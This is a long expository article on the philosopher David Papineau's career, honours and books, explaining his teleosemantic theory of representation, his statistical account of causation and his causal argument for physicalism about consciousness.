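# David Papineau: Career, Books and Public Writing

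## Who is David Papineau, and what has his career been?

David Papineau (born 1947) is a British philosopher of mind and science who has been a professor at King's College London since 1990. Most of his work is about how thoughts represent things, what consciousness is, and what it takes for one event to cause another. He has also written a good deal about sport. *Professor David Papineau FBA*, the British Academy's profile from his election as a fellow in 2025, credits him with ten books. Another, *Causation*, followed in 2026.

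Naturalism and realism come up throughout Papineau's work. Naturalism is the view that reality contains nothing supernatural and that philosophy should work alongside science. A philosopher could accept one of these claims without the other. The announcement of Papineau's lectures on the subject in Estonia, *Gottlob Frege Lectures in Theoretical Philosophy 2011, Tartu (Estonia)* (Logic List Mailing Archive), separated ontological naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the kinds of thing that science studies, from methodological naturalism, the view that philosophers have no special method of their own, such as the analysis of concepts. Papineau holds both. Realism is the view that the world is as it is independently of what we think, and that our beliefs can be true of it.

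Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything with physical effects, including the mind, is itself physical. In a 2013 interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*, Papineau pointed out that his argument for physicalism gives no immediate reason to think that numbers or moral properties are physical if they have no physical effects. He rejects both forms of dualism, the opposing view that conscious minds, or their conscious properties, are something over and above the physical. Substance dualists believe in a non-physical mind or soul. Property dualists may accept that a person is made entirely of matter but hold that some of that person's properties, such as the felt quality of a pain, are not physical.

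### Durban and Cambridge

Papineau was born in Como, Italy, where his father was working after the war. According to the short biography on his website, he went to school in Trinidad, Lancashire and London before the family moved to Durban, South Africa, in 1956, when he was eight or nine. He stayed for twelve years and took a degree in mathematics and statistics at the University of Natal in the mid-1960s.

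Papineau describes how he came to philosophy in *Scenes from My Philosophical Development*. He recalls that most of his friends were arts students, that Sartre and Marx were in fashion, and that his friends pressed their writings on him, most of them illegal in apartheid South Africa. He agreed with the politics but found the books obscure and dogmatic as philosophy. Then in his final year he came by chance on *The Problem of Knowledge* by A. J. Ayer, an English philosopher in the empiricist tradition. Ayer led him to Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, the doctrine that careful analysis can break our statements down into simple parts that correspond to simple facts. Papineau admits that neither philosopher had much to do with the country he was living in, but he liked that a reader could always see what they were claiming and how the argument was supposed to go. He now thinks their clear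 style hid many doubtful assumptions, but he still regards it as the best way to do philosophy.

Memories like this get neater over the years, but the account fits what came later in most respects. The exception is that Papineau, while keeping Ayer's and Russell's manner, gave up their method, which was to try to solve problems by logical analysis. He told Marshall that the philosopher's task is always to find a synthetic theory that fits the empirical evidence, meaning one that makes a claim about the world rather than just unpacking the meanings of our words.

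Papineau's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a junior lectureship in mathematics at Natal in 1967 and a period in 1968 as an assistant statistician at the Department of Economic Affairs in Whitehall. He told Marshall that mathematics had been "great" but did not help with many of the things that puzzled him, and he wanted to understand everything. The statistics became useful much later in his work on causation, where he argues that the practice of statisticians is the key to what causes are. By 2019 he was presenting this work to a branch of the Royal Statistical Society.

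In the autumn of 1968 Papineau began a second undergraduate degree at King's College, Cambridge, in Moral Sciences, the university's old name for philosophy. He finished it in two years, then moved to Peterhouse, also in Cambridge, for a PhD on conceptual change and scientific rationality, which he received in 1974. According to the British Academy, his supervisor was Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher of science. The topic was widely discussed at the time. Thomas Kuhn had argued in the 1960s that when scientists replace one theory with another, the meanings of their terms shift too. If "mass" means different things in the old and new theories, it is unclear whether the two disagree, and so unclear how anyone could have a good reason for preferring the new one.

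### From Reading to King's

Papineau's first job in philosophy was in the sociology department at the University of Reading, where he lectured on the philosophy of social science until 1977. His first book, *For Science in the Social Sciences*, came out the following year. A reference entry, *Papineau, David*, says he started at Reading in 1974, while his own biography and CV both say 1973. The earlier date is better because it fits his recollection that he stayed four years. He would have started before Cambridge formally awarded his doctorate, which may explain the later date.

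He moved from Reading to the philosophy department at Macquarie University in Sydney (1977–79), then returned to London for a one-year post at Birkbeck College (1979–80). From 1981 to 1990 he taught in Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, first as an assistant lecturer and then as a lecturer. While there he published *Reality and Representation* (1987), his first extended account of how beliefs get their content. In 1990 he became Professor of Philosophy of Science at King's College London, where he has remained since.

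He ran the philosophy department there from 1996 to 1999 and again from 2007 to 2011. From 2001 to 2005, he convened the research panel for philosophy, law and religious studies at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder of British research.

Papineau supervised the doctorate of Stathis Psillos, now a professor in Athens. According to the Rotman Institute's *Stathis Psillos*, Psillos received his PhD from King's in 1994 and was assistant editor and then deputy editor of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* between 1993 and 1998. Papineau edited the journal for most or all of that time.

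Papineau has given talks at schools as well as universities. His list of talks for 2013 to 2022 includes some on mind and brain, or mind and body, to pupils at several London schools and, in November 2014, at a science school in Sakhnin, an Arab town in northern Israel. The day before the Sakhnin talk, he had spoken about causation and thermodynamics at a research institute in Tel Aviv.

### Half of each year in New York

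In November 2013 the philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced in *Papineau, C. Wilson to take up half-time appointments at CUNY* (2013) that Papineau had accepted a half-time post at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). He would spend one semester a year there for at least five years, starting in spring 2015, and the rest of the year at King's. In New York he would teach a graduate seminar and work with PhD students.

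According to Papineau's dated news notes, his 2015 seminar was "The Metaphysics of Sense Experience", and he gave a named lecture on the same theme to the department that March. His later seminars were "Causation and Related Topics" (2017), "Mental Representation" (2018), "Mind, Brain and Consciousness" (2019) and "Intervention, Causation and Decision" (2020). He was also there in spring 2016, but the notes don't give that year's course title. The 2015 seminar shares its subject with his book *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), and he taught the two on causation while working towards his book on that subject.

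The split year also gave him time to write. He worked for King's only in the first half of each academic year, so when King's gave him leave in the autumns of 2015 and 2016, he had no regular classes until he flew out at the end of the following January. He set aside the first period for his book on sport and the second for his book on perception.

Papineau's sixth spring term in New York, in 2020, was one more than the original five and his last. Guests at his seminar that term included Jonathan Schaffer, Michael Strevens and Barry Loewer, all well-known writers on metaphysics or the philosophy of science. The pandemic scattered the class in mid-March, but it kept meeting every week, with Papineau in England, some of the others still in New York, and the rest as far apart as Arizona and Hungary. In January 2021 he wrote that the pandemic "has curtailed my spring terms in New York" and that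 he was back at King's for the semester.

Sources disagree about when Papineau's New York appointment ended, but those notes show that his time there ended in 2020. His own biography, the British Academy and the Collège de France's *David Papineau* all give that date. King's College London's staff page, *Professor David Papineau*, dates the arrangement from 2015 to 2021, perhaps because the appointment formally continued for another academic year, but he did not go out to teach in spring 2021. His CV, which he has evidently not updated, still lists the New York chair among his current positions. He has since returned as a visitor. The CUNY logic and metaphysics seminar had to cancel his talk on "The Statistical Nature of Causation" in March 2020, and he gave one there under the same title two years later.

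In the meantime he ran the master's programme in philosophy of medicine at King's. He called this "something of a new departure", though he had already helped to host a workshop on medical knowledge and medical duties in 2013. In 2021 he gave more medical talks, one on equipoise, meaning the genuine uncertainty doctors are supposed to have about which treatment is better before they randomise patients, and another on AI prediction and legally protected characteristics such as race and sex. That autumn he taught philosophy of biology, in person again, and the following spring he had a semester's leave to work on the causation book.

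### Offices and honours

Papineau has been president of three of the main British philosophical bodies. From 1993 to 1995 he led the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the national society for his first specialism, which has more recently listed him as a vice-president. In 2009–10 he was president of the Mind Association, which is responsible for *Mind*, one of the oldest philosophy journals in English. In 2013–14 he was president of the Aristotelian Society, which has met regularly in London since the nineteenth century to hear and discuss philosophy papers. Its presidents serve for a year and give a paper. Papineau gave his in October 2013 on sensory experience and representation, and took the subject to New York a little over a year later.

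Papineau edited the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, a leading journal in the field, from 1994 to 1998 by his own account, or from 1993 to 1998 according to the biography sent out with the Estonian lectures. Both sources date his Leverhulme research fellowship, which funds time away from teaching, to 1999–2000. He dates his Mind Association research fellowship to 2006, while the biography dates it to 2007. His own dates seem safer to use.

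Papineau has given two invited lecture series named after founders of analytic philosophy. He gave the Rudolf Carnap Lectures in Bochum, Germany, over three days in March 2010. The programme in the Logic List Mailing Archive's *Rudolf Carnap Lecture & International Graduate Workshop* is all about consciousness and its place in the physical world. It includes a session on "The Intuition of Distinctness", his name for the persistent feeling that conscious states cannot simply be brain states. He gave the Gottlob Frege Lectures in Tartu, Estonia, in the summer of 2011, under the title "Varieties of Naturalism".

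King's held a two-day conference on "The Philosophy of David Papineau" in October 2017, a few weeks after he turned seventy. He lists it among his talks as the 70th Birthday Conference.

In 2024 Papineau received a rarer invitation, to lecture at the Collège de France in Paris, a public institution that awards no degrees and whose professors lecture free of charge to anyone who turns up. Its assembly of professors invited him at the suggestion of François Recanati, who holds the chair in philosophy of language and mind (Collège de France, *Thoughts and Things conferences*, 2024). He gave four lectures in English, on successive Mondays from 18 November to 9 December. They were titled "Ecological Minds", "Stop Making Senses", "Indexicality" and "Confusions about Consciousness" (Collège de France, *Thoughts and Things*, poster, 2024). Papineau said they would cover "pretty much everything I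 think about mental representation". Some of the material went back years. He had given a paper called "Stop Making Senses" in Dubrovnik in 2018, and one on indexicality, the way words and thoughts such as "I" and "now" depend on who has them and when, at a Paris conference in Recanati's honour in 2014.

Papineau was elected to the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, in July 2025, when he was 77. He was one of 58 new UK Fellows, out of 92 new Fellows in total that year, and joined a fellowship of over 1,800 (British Academy, 2025). In King's College London's announcement, *Arts & Humanities academics awarded British Academy Fellowship* (2025), he said he was pleased not least for the philosophy department, which had "nurtured and supported my work for thirty-five years".

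## What has he argued about representation, science and causation?

In his first book, *For Science in the Social Sciences* (1978), Papineau argued that the study of society can be properly scientific. His second, *Theory and Meaning* (1979), grew out of his doctoral work on whether scientific terms change meaning when theories change.

In his more ambitious third book, *Reality and Representation* (1987), Papineau defended realism with a theory of what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another.

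### How can a brain state be about anything?

A belief is true or false depending on how things are. Papineau's 2016 chapter *Teleosemantics* gives the example of the belief that Elvis Presley once visited Paris, which is true if he went there and false otherwise. If this belief is a state of somebody's brain, it is hard to see how a pattern of firing brain cells could be true or false, or have anything to do with Presley's travels.

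When Papineau published "Representation and Explanation" in 1984, many philosophers of mind were functionalists, who think a state is a belief or a pain because of its place in a network of causes and effects. Papineau thought this left truth unexplained. According to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive, functionalism looks only at the structure of the cognitive mechanism, and an account of meaning must also consider what mental states are for.

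Causes alone don't seem to be enough to determine what a belief is about. Suppose a walker believes there is a snake on the path. Snakes can cause this belief, but so can ropes in bad light. If the belief were about whatever causes it, it would be about snakes-or-ropes, and a walker who formed it on seeing a rope would not be mistaken.

Teleosemantics is the theory that what a mental state represents depends on its biological purpose. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but pumping is its purpose because only pumping explains why natural selection favoured hearts. Purposes allow for mistakes, since a diseased heart that pumps badly still has the purpose of pumping.

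Thirst makes an animal restless and sends it in search of something to drink. Of all thirst's effects, getting water is the one that explains why it evolved, so on Papineau's theory getting water is what the desire is for and what would satisfy it. If the animal also believes that there is water behind the hill, the desire and the belief together send it over the hill. The trip will get it water only if there is water there. Papineau's theory counts this as the belief's truth condition because it is the condition under which the belief helps to satisfy the desire. If the water has dried up, the belief is still about water behind the hill, but it is false.

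The theory also covers much simpler creatures. A signal from a frog's visual system makes the frog shoot out its tongue in a certain direction, and the purpose of the tongue-snapping system is to catch insects. The signal therefore represents an insect in that direction. Anyone who knows this can predict when the frog will snap and when it will succeed.

An obvious worry is that people have beliefs about telephones and tax returns, which played no part in human evolution. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) allows several sources of purpose besides genetic selection. An inherited mechanism can have the purpose of producing new states suited to new conditions. Cultural traits can spread because of their effects, and something like selection may also occur among the connections in a single brain as it learns.

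### Why this was meant to support realism

Papineau's three main opponents in the book, Hilary Putnam, Michael Dummett and Donald Davidson, all tied truth to human judgement in some way. Putnam had argued that a true claim is one that people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. Dummett doubted that we could understand a sentence whose truth nobody could ever detect. Davidson thought that we can't interpret someone as having beliefs unless we take most of them to be true, so nobody could be wrong about nearly everything. According to the publisher's description, Papineau held that a biological analysis makes reality and human judgement "conceptually quite independent of each other".

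A representation can be false because having a purpose doesn't guarantee fulfilling it. Suppose a monkey's leopard alarm gives nine false warnings for every true one. Natural selection may still favour the alarm, since running from nothing does little harm and staying put near a leopard can be fatal. The alarm still represents leopards, despite usually being wrong, because leopards are what make running worthwhile. On this view, whether a warning is true depends only on whether a leopard is there, not on whether anyone could find out.

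The separation isn't complete, since some of those alarms must have been true in the past for selection to have had anything to favour. But this tie is much weaker than any of the three opponents wanted.

It also raises the problem of scepticism, because if our beliefs could be widely false, we need some reason to trust them. Papineau answered that people can take practical steps to avoid error. Someone who doubts a thermometer can test it and replace it if necessary, and can do much the same with a doubtful way of forming beliefs. This won't satisfy a sceptic who demands a proof without assumptions, but Papineau didn't think justified belief required one.

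Michael Devitt, in his review article *Naturalistic Representation* (1991), called the book "rich, wide-ranging, and bold". He noted that it also covered mathematics and morality, and that fitting so much into fewer than 250 pages had meant skimping on detail.

### Swampman

In 1987, the year the book came out, Davidson published a thought experiment that has been a problem for teleosemantics ever since. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact copy of a living person. The copy seems to notice that it is standing in water and to want to get to dry land. But it has no evolutionary history, so its states have no biological purposes, and the theory appears to imply that it has no beliefs or desires.

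For some years Papineau gave the usual reply, that a powerful scientific theory can overrule our intuitions about odd cases. Then Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student at King's, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Papineau suggested that it might be wrong because they might still be conscious. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing a person is clearly worse because people have plans, projects and relationships, which a creature without beliefs or desires couldn't have.

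Papineau tells this story in his 2001 article *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, where he gives a different reply. He argues that merely imaginary cases are irrelevant. Chemists have found that the clear, drinkable liquid in our rivers is H2O. We can imagine another liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same and quenches thirst, but this is no evidence against chemistry, which concerns the liquid we actually have. Teleosemantics, likewise, is a claim about the states that play the role of beliefs in the actual world, all of which have histories of selection. When we ask whom it is wrong to eat, we care about the role and not the history, so it would be wrong to eat Swampman.

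Papineau accepted that the theory would be false if there were plenty of real Swamppeople. He took no position on whether the imaginary Swampperson has beliefs, which he thought depended on how English speakers happen to use the word "belief".

Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water doesn't hold. Water's molecular structure explains why it behaves as it does, but a history of selection doesn't explain how a brain state works now, since Swampman's states would work the same way without one. And it isn't enough that all actual beliefs have such histories. All water is also the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water.

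Papineau replied in 2022 that Schulte was asking for the wrong explanation. For a natural kind, he argued, we need to explain why the same features keep occurring together. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, wide mouths or beaks, and an ability to swoop. They share these features because catching insects in flight posed similar problems for all of them and natural selection produced similar solutions, not because they inherited the combination from a shared ancestor. Representational systems also evolved many times. Sophisticated eyes alone appeared separately in dozens of lineages. Yet these systems have much in common, including the ability to recognise a thing from different angles and to improve with learning. On Papineau's view, their shared history of selection explains the resemblance and is therefore what makes them representational.

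This time he concluded that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". He also thought much of the earlier discussion about roles and the states that fill them had been misplaced.

The new argument gives a better reason for bringing in history, but it isn't conclusive. An explanation of why a group of features keeps recurring doesn't obviously exclude a single creature that has all of them by accident. To exclude it, Papineau also needs to show that whatever unifies a kind decides what belongs to it. His reply doesn't answer Sundt-Ohlsen's question either. Papineau could still say that we care about the role, but then Swampman would lack beliefs while having everything that makes beliefs matter to us. The dispute may matter less than the argument suggests, because Papineau allows that philosophers can do useful work on representation without bringing in history.

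### Three other books

*Philosophical Naturalism* (1993) combined the theory of representation with the causal argument for physicalism, and Papineau now offers a revised text free on his website. *The Roots of Reason* (2003) collects essays on rationality, evolution and probability. *Philosophical Devices* (2012) draws on his training in mathematics to introduce the technical ideas that philosophy students often encounter, such as sets, proofs, probabilities and possible worlds.

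### What makes one thing the cause of another?

Papineau has worked on causation for about as long as he has worked on representation. He approaches it through causal inference, the statistical techniques for working out causes from correlations. For example, someone might keep a record of 200 days, half with low air pressure and half with high, noting whether the barometer fell and whether a storm came.

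| | Low pressure | High pressure | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Barometer falls | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Storms | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Both | 48 | 1 | 49 |
| Storms on days with a fall | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Storms on days without a fall | 60% | 10% | 19% |

Over the whole period, storms follow 54% of barometer falls and 19% of non-falls, so the barometer is a useful guide. But the chance of a storm is 60% on low-pressure days and 10% on high-pressure days, whether or not the barometer falls. Statisticians say that pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm. On low-pressure days, the proportion with both a fall and a storm (0.48) equals the product of the proportions with each (0.8 × 0.6). Over all 200 days, the proportion with both is 0.245, well above the 0.1575 expected if falls and storms were independent.

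The figures alone don't show that low pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm, though that is the natural conclusion. They would look the same if the barometer changed the pressure and the pressure then brought the storm, so some further fact is needed to tell which is right. Suppose the needle sometimes sticks, equally often at high and low pressure. Sticking affects whether the barometer falls, so if the barometer controlled the pressure, sticking would affect the pressure too. It doesn't, so the influence must run from pressure to barometer. A separate influence on storms could settle the direction between pressure and storms in the same way.

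In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) traces such reasoning to two principles. The first, which he names after the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is that if two quantities are correlated, one causes the other, perhaps indirectly, or they have a common cause. The second, the Faithfulness Condition, is that if two quantities are not correlated, they have no such causal link. Both have extended versions that cover screening off.

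Researchers must also assume that they haven't left out any common causes. Epidemiologists think they can often avoid this by choosing carefully what to measure, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. Papineau doesn't take sides. He asks why the method works when researchers have left nothing out.

### From probabilities to directed laws

Papineau first argued that causes are nothing more than patterns of probability. He published "Probabilities and Causes" in 1985, though in 2025 he cited papers from 1992 and 2001 as his statements of the view. He was still defending it in his 2013 interview with Marshall. Other philosophers had objected that scientists never infer causes from statistics without making some causal assumptions. Papineau replied that this was only a point about practice. In his view, scientists would be foolish not to use what they already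 know, but it doesn't follow that causes are anything more than probabilities.

Given certain assumptions, the view yields a definition of causation. A causes B if they are correlated, everything correlated with A is also correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A. By this definition, the barometer's falls do not cause storms, because the sticking needle is correlated with the falls but not with storms.

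Papineau now thinks the view fails because causes are not always correlated with their effects. In an example from Germund Hesslow, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancies, which themselves cause thromboses. If the pill causes two extra thromboses in every thousand women and prevents two, women who take it will get thromboses as often as women who don't, even though it affects thrombosis in two ways. Applied mechanically, the two principles would even imply, absurdly, that thromboses cause pregnancy.

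Such perfect cancelling would be a fluke, and working scientists can usually ignore it. But philosophers who think that causes simply *are* patterns of correlation can't ignore it, because their view implies that it can't happen. Papineau's 2001 paper was subtitled "Why infidelity provides no grounds to divorce causes from probabilities", where "infidelity" means a failure of faithfulness. By 2025 he had come to think that it did provide grounds.

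His new theory looks for causes in the laws that produce the correlations. Suppose weight (W) and anxiety (A) both affect blood pressure (H). A medical statistician might write:

W = e₁
A = e₂
H = aW + bA + e₃

Here a and b are fixed numbers, and each e stands for all the other influences on a quantity. The equations alone can't show whether weight and anxiety cause blood pressure or causation runs the other way, because simple algebra turns the last equation into one for weight in terms of blood pressure. Papineau's solution is to look at the e terms. They are independent of one another in the original version but not after the rearrangement, because the same original influences then appear in more than one of them.

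On this theory, X causes Y if X comes before Y in a chain of deterministic laws, with independent outside influences at each step. Papineau calls this a return to the old idea that causation is a matter of regularity, with a direction built into the regularities. In *Causation: Science, Statistics and Metaphysics*, Papineau (2026) develops the theory at length under the name "directed regularities", both for philosophers and for readers new to the statistics. In Closer To Truth's *Five Questions with David Papineau* (2024), he said that he had had ideas on the subject for decades, and that the recent surge of interest in causal inference had made the book much easier to write. The publisher scheduled the book for the end of October 2026.

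The change lets Papineau explain both principles. If two quantities depend on entirely separate sets of independent influences, they can't be correlated. Correlated quantities must therefore share some influence, or one must depend on the other, which is Reichenbach's Principle. The Faithfulness Condition usually holds, with exceptions such as the pill. The theory also deals with some correlations that have no causal meaning, such as the one between Venice's water level and London's bread prices. Both have risen since 1800, but no law connects them within a given year.

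Papineau thinks his theory does better than its main rival, James Woodward's interventionism. For Woodward, one thing causes another if the two would be correlated when an intervention set the first independently of the second's other causes. The cancelling pill is a difficulty for this view too, because giving women the pill might leave the rate of thrombosis unchanged. Woodward replies by distinguishing a cause's contribution along one path from its total effect, but whether this works is disputed. Papineau adds that ordinary actions are rarely interventions in Woodward's sense. For example, richer parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and wealth also helps children in exams, so comparing exam results between schools will make the expensive ones look better than they are.

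One problem for Papineau's theory is that statisticians can sometimes construct equations with independent outside influences that run against the true direction of causation. He dismisses these equations as artificial, for instance because they aren't genuine laws or wouldn't hold if further quantities were added, and leaves the detailed defence to the book. Much depends on that defence, because his theory uses the independence of the influences to explain the direction of causation. Other critics have imagined a world containing only two hard particles, in which one bumps into the other and moves it. That looks like causation without any of the larger structure the theory requires. Papineau replies that we can imagine such a world but it isn't really possible, which few people will accept unless they already find the theory convincing.

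Quantum mechanics presents a more serious difficulty, because it doesn't depend on imaginary cases. Papineau's explanation of causal inference requires deterministic laws, and on most interpretations of quantum mechanics the world isn't deterministic. Experiments on pairs of entangled particles have found correlations that no state of their common source could screen off. Papineau replies that these correlations show up only under carefully controlled conditions. Entangled particles normally interact with their surroundings first, which makes the results independent, so everyday causes produce the same statistical patterns as they would if the laws were deterministic. He calls the laws "pseudo-deterministic".

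This is a good defence of causal inference as a method, but less clearly of the definition, which now has to allow laws that only behave as if they were deterministic. Papineau doubts that there is always a fact about what caused what in a single undetermined case. In June 2026 he gave a talk on how far the theory needs adjusting for quantum mechanics, which the London School of Economics announced in *Sigma Club Seminar by David Papineau (KCL)* (2026).

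## What has he argued about consciousness and sensory experience?

Papineau's case for physicalism also depends on causation. He presents it at the start of *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), but spends much of the book on why people find physicalism so hard to believe even when they accept the argument for it. He had already introduced the subject to general readers in the cartoon book *Introducing Consciousness* (2000).

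### The causal argument

Suppose someone with a headache reaches for the aspirin. The argument has three premises:

1. Conscious states have physical effects. The headache makes the arm move.
2. Every physical effect has a full physical cause. This is the completeness of physics. The arm moves because nerve signals make its muscles contract, and those signals have earlier electrical and chemical causes.
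3. The physical effects of conscious states don't regularly have two separate full causes.

If the headache were something over and above the brain activity, the movement would have two causes, each sufficient by itself. Sundström's *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* gives the example of two bullets entering a man's heart at the same time. But it would be very strange if there were two sufficient causes whenever anyone acted on a feeling, so Papineau concludes that the headache is physical.

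A dualist has to reject one of the premises. Descartes thought that minds move bodies, which is incompatible with the second premise. Epiphenomenalists reject the first, holding that the brain produces conscious states that have no effects. Papineau objects that nature contains no other properties without effects. Epiphenomenalism also implies that consciousness has no influence on what anyone, including epiphenomenalists, believes about it.

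Papineau counts a property as material if the physical facts completely fix it, so the argument doesn't show that pain is one particular kind of brain state. Pain could instead be a pattern of organisation that brain cells realise. He often writes as if pain were identical to some type of neural firing, but this is mostly for simplicity, and he told Marshall that he wasn't sure he believed in such strict identities. When Rick Lewis of *Philosophy Now* asked him whether physics was a good way to understand people, Papineau answered "Certainly not", because ideas like intention and action describe us in ways that don't depend on our physical make-up.

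Some critics doubt the second premise. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* argues that the laws of physics don't entail it, because absences can be causes too, and that fundamental physics may not contain causes. In a footnote to *The Problem of Consciousness* (2020), a handbook chapter, Papineau suggests a version that avoids the word "cause", in which earlier physical events, together with physical laws, determine every physical event or its chance of happening. He thinks this still leaves no room for an independent mind to make a difference.

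### Why physicalism came late

Papineau argues in *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001) that philosophers didn't accept this seemingly simple argument centuries ago because scientists hadn't yet accepted the completeness of physics. From Newton's time until the twentieth century, scientists generally allowed that magnetic, chemical, vital and mental forces could move matter, as well as gravity and impact. Papineau had once thought that completeness followed from the conservation of energy and momentum, but a special mental force could in principle conserve both, just as gravity does.

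In his account, scientists changed their minds in the mid-twentieth century because they had come to understand in detail how neurons work. Between 1958 and 1970, philosophers including Herbert Feigl, J. J. C. Smart, David Lewis and Donald Davidson published the now standard arguments for physicalism.

An admiring blog post, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011), noted that some of this history is openly speculative. The timing alone wouldn't prove much, since much else changed in philosophy over the same years. Papineau's better evidence is that all these philosophers argued from some version of completeness.

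### Two ways of thinking about one thing

In the 1980s Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she first sees something red, she finds out what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts.

Papineau agrees that Mary gains something, but he thinks she gains a new concept, not knowledge of a new property. She could already think about the experience of red as a neuroscientist does, as a state of the visual cortex. Now she can also think about the same state using a phenomenal concept, a way of thinking about an experience that people gain by having it.

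In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* (2003), he compares phenomenal concepts to quotation. We can refer to a word by putting it between quotation marks. Similarly, he suggests, we refer to an experience by thinking "that experience: ..." and filling the gap with the experience itself or an imagined copy of it.

Papineau argues that pain and neural firing are identical, and that we learn this from evidence, such as finding that they always occur together and have the same causes and effects. Similarly, someone could know Archie Leach from school and admire Cary Grant in films without realising that they were the same man, and could not work it out just by thinking about the two names. Papineau is therefore a dualist about concepts but not about the things they refer to.

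Concepts like these seem to conflict with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a private language, one whose words get their meaning from experiences that only the speaker has. Papineau told Marshall that they do conflict, and that this counts against Wittgenstein.

### Why it still seems false

People who hear that pain is the firing of certain neurons usually want to know why that firing should hurt, but nobody wonders why sodium chloride should give rise to salt. In 1983 Joseph Levine called this difference the "explanatory gap". A common account attributes it to the fact that someone who knew all the physics could in principle work out that sodium chloride must be the white, crystalline stuff that dissolves in water, but not what a brain state feels like.

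Papineau thinks people, himself included, feel the gap because they don't really believe that pain and the firing are the same thing. This is the intuition of distinctness. If we assume there are two things, it is natural to ask why they go together. He points out that even philosophers who reject dualism write that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it. Those phrases suggest two separate things, like fire and the smoke it gives rise to, rather than one thing with two names, like sodium chloride and salt.

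He also says that most people can easily imagine a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no conscious life. By contrast, they are just puzzled if someone asks them to imagine Marilyn Monroe existing without Norma Jean Baker, because they know the two were the same woman.

The 2002 book traces the intuition to phenomenal concepts. Susan Blackmore's review, *No way in to Moggy's mind* (2003), illustrates the idea with chocolate. Imagining the taste brings back a faint copy of it, while thinking about chocolate-sensitive neurons doesn't. But a thought can be about a taste without containing it, just as the word "lemon" can refer to a sour fruit without being sour. In 1993, Papineau had named the "antipathetic fallacy", the mistake of inferring that the thought about neurons must be about something else because it leaves the taste out.

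By 2020 Papineau listed this as one of six possible causes of the intuition, which might all reinforce one another. Religious tradition is another. A third is a tendency to sort everything we see into things with minds, which move themselves, and physical things, which move only when something else acts on them. Many psychologists think this tendency begins in infancy.

He uses the same diagnosis against Saul Kripke. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, neither could ever occur without the other, yet it seems that they could. We can explain away a similar impression about heat and molecular motion by saying that we are imagining something else that feels hot. Kripke argued that this won't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Papineau replies that we have the impression because we don't quite believe that pain and the nerve firing are the same thing. He told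 Marshall that this is no more a flaw in the theory than the feeling that the Earth is at rest is a flaw in Copernicus's.

Explaining where an intuition comes from doesn't show that it is wrong, so Papineau also argues that the intuition is no evidence against physicalism. Epiphenomenalists agree with physicalists about how the brain works, and therefore about what makes people say that consciousness seems non-physical, so people would say it just as often whichever side was right. This argument doesn't answer dualists who think that non-physical minds affect the brain, and Papineau still needs the causal argument against them. His diagnosis is also hard to test. If it is right, the gap would disappear for anyone who fully accepted physicalism, but Papineau finds it hard to do so himself.

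### The exchange with David Chalmers

Papineau reviewed *The Conscious Mind* (1996) for the *Times Literary Supplement*. In the book, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that physics can't explain consciousness and that we need fundamental laws connecting the two. According to Chalmers's letter in reply, *Response to Papineau* (1996), Papineau said in the review that conscious states simply are brain states, and that asking why makes no more sense than asking why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens.

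Chalmers answered that someone who had both concepts, and knew all the microscopic physical facts, could work out that Twain was Clemens. Papineau admitted that nobody could work out the link between mind and brain in this way. Elsewhere in science, the only principles we can't derive from anything deeper are the fundamental laws of physics. So Chalmers thought Papineau had accepted a fundamental law and called it an identity, "thus saving materialism in letter if not in spirit".

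Papineau's 2020 chapter gives several answers, one of them historical. Nineteenth-century chemists concluded that salt is sodium chloride because they noticed that the two always occurred together and had some of the same causes and effects. They didn't derive this from physics, which was nowhere near advanced enough, and they weren't left wondering why one produced the other.

He also argues that a derivation couldn't explain the identity, since nothing has to make a thing the same as itself. A derivation could explain why salt dissolves, but the identity of pain with neural firing can likewise explain why a trapped nerve hurts and why aspirin helps, however we discovered that identity.

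The historical answer misses Chalmers's point, which was about what someone could derive in principle. Papineau admits that his examples may be "less than conclusive". The other answer is better. If pain and the firing are one thing, there is nothing for a law to connect. But this helps only if they are one thing, and Chalmers took the failure of derivation as a reason to think they aren't.

Papineau's best reply is to question that reason. It assumes that having a phenomenal concept of an experience means knowing everything essential about it, so that if pain were physical, we could tell just by thinking about it. We learn through introspection which experiences we are having, but no ordinary source of information is guaranteed to reveal the whole nature of its object. This reply removes the argument that the identity must be false but leaves the contrast with salt, which Papineau seems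 willing to accept.

Chalmers also complained that the review treated him as an epiphenomenalist. He had discussed another possibility, taken from Bertrand Russell, that consciousness may be part of the nature of matter in itself, since physics describes only what matter does. Papineau replies that on this view something unconscious could have filled the same role and obeyed the same laws, so being conscious still makes no difference to what happens.

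### When there may be no answer

Chalmers said that Papineau would still need a theory of which things are conscious and how their states feel, unless he "implausibly" denied that there was a fact of the matter. Papineau said in his 2002 book and 2003 article that there is no fact of the matter in some cases.

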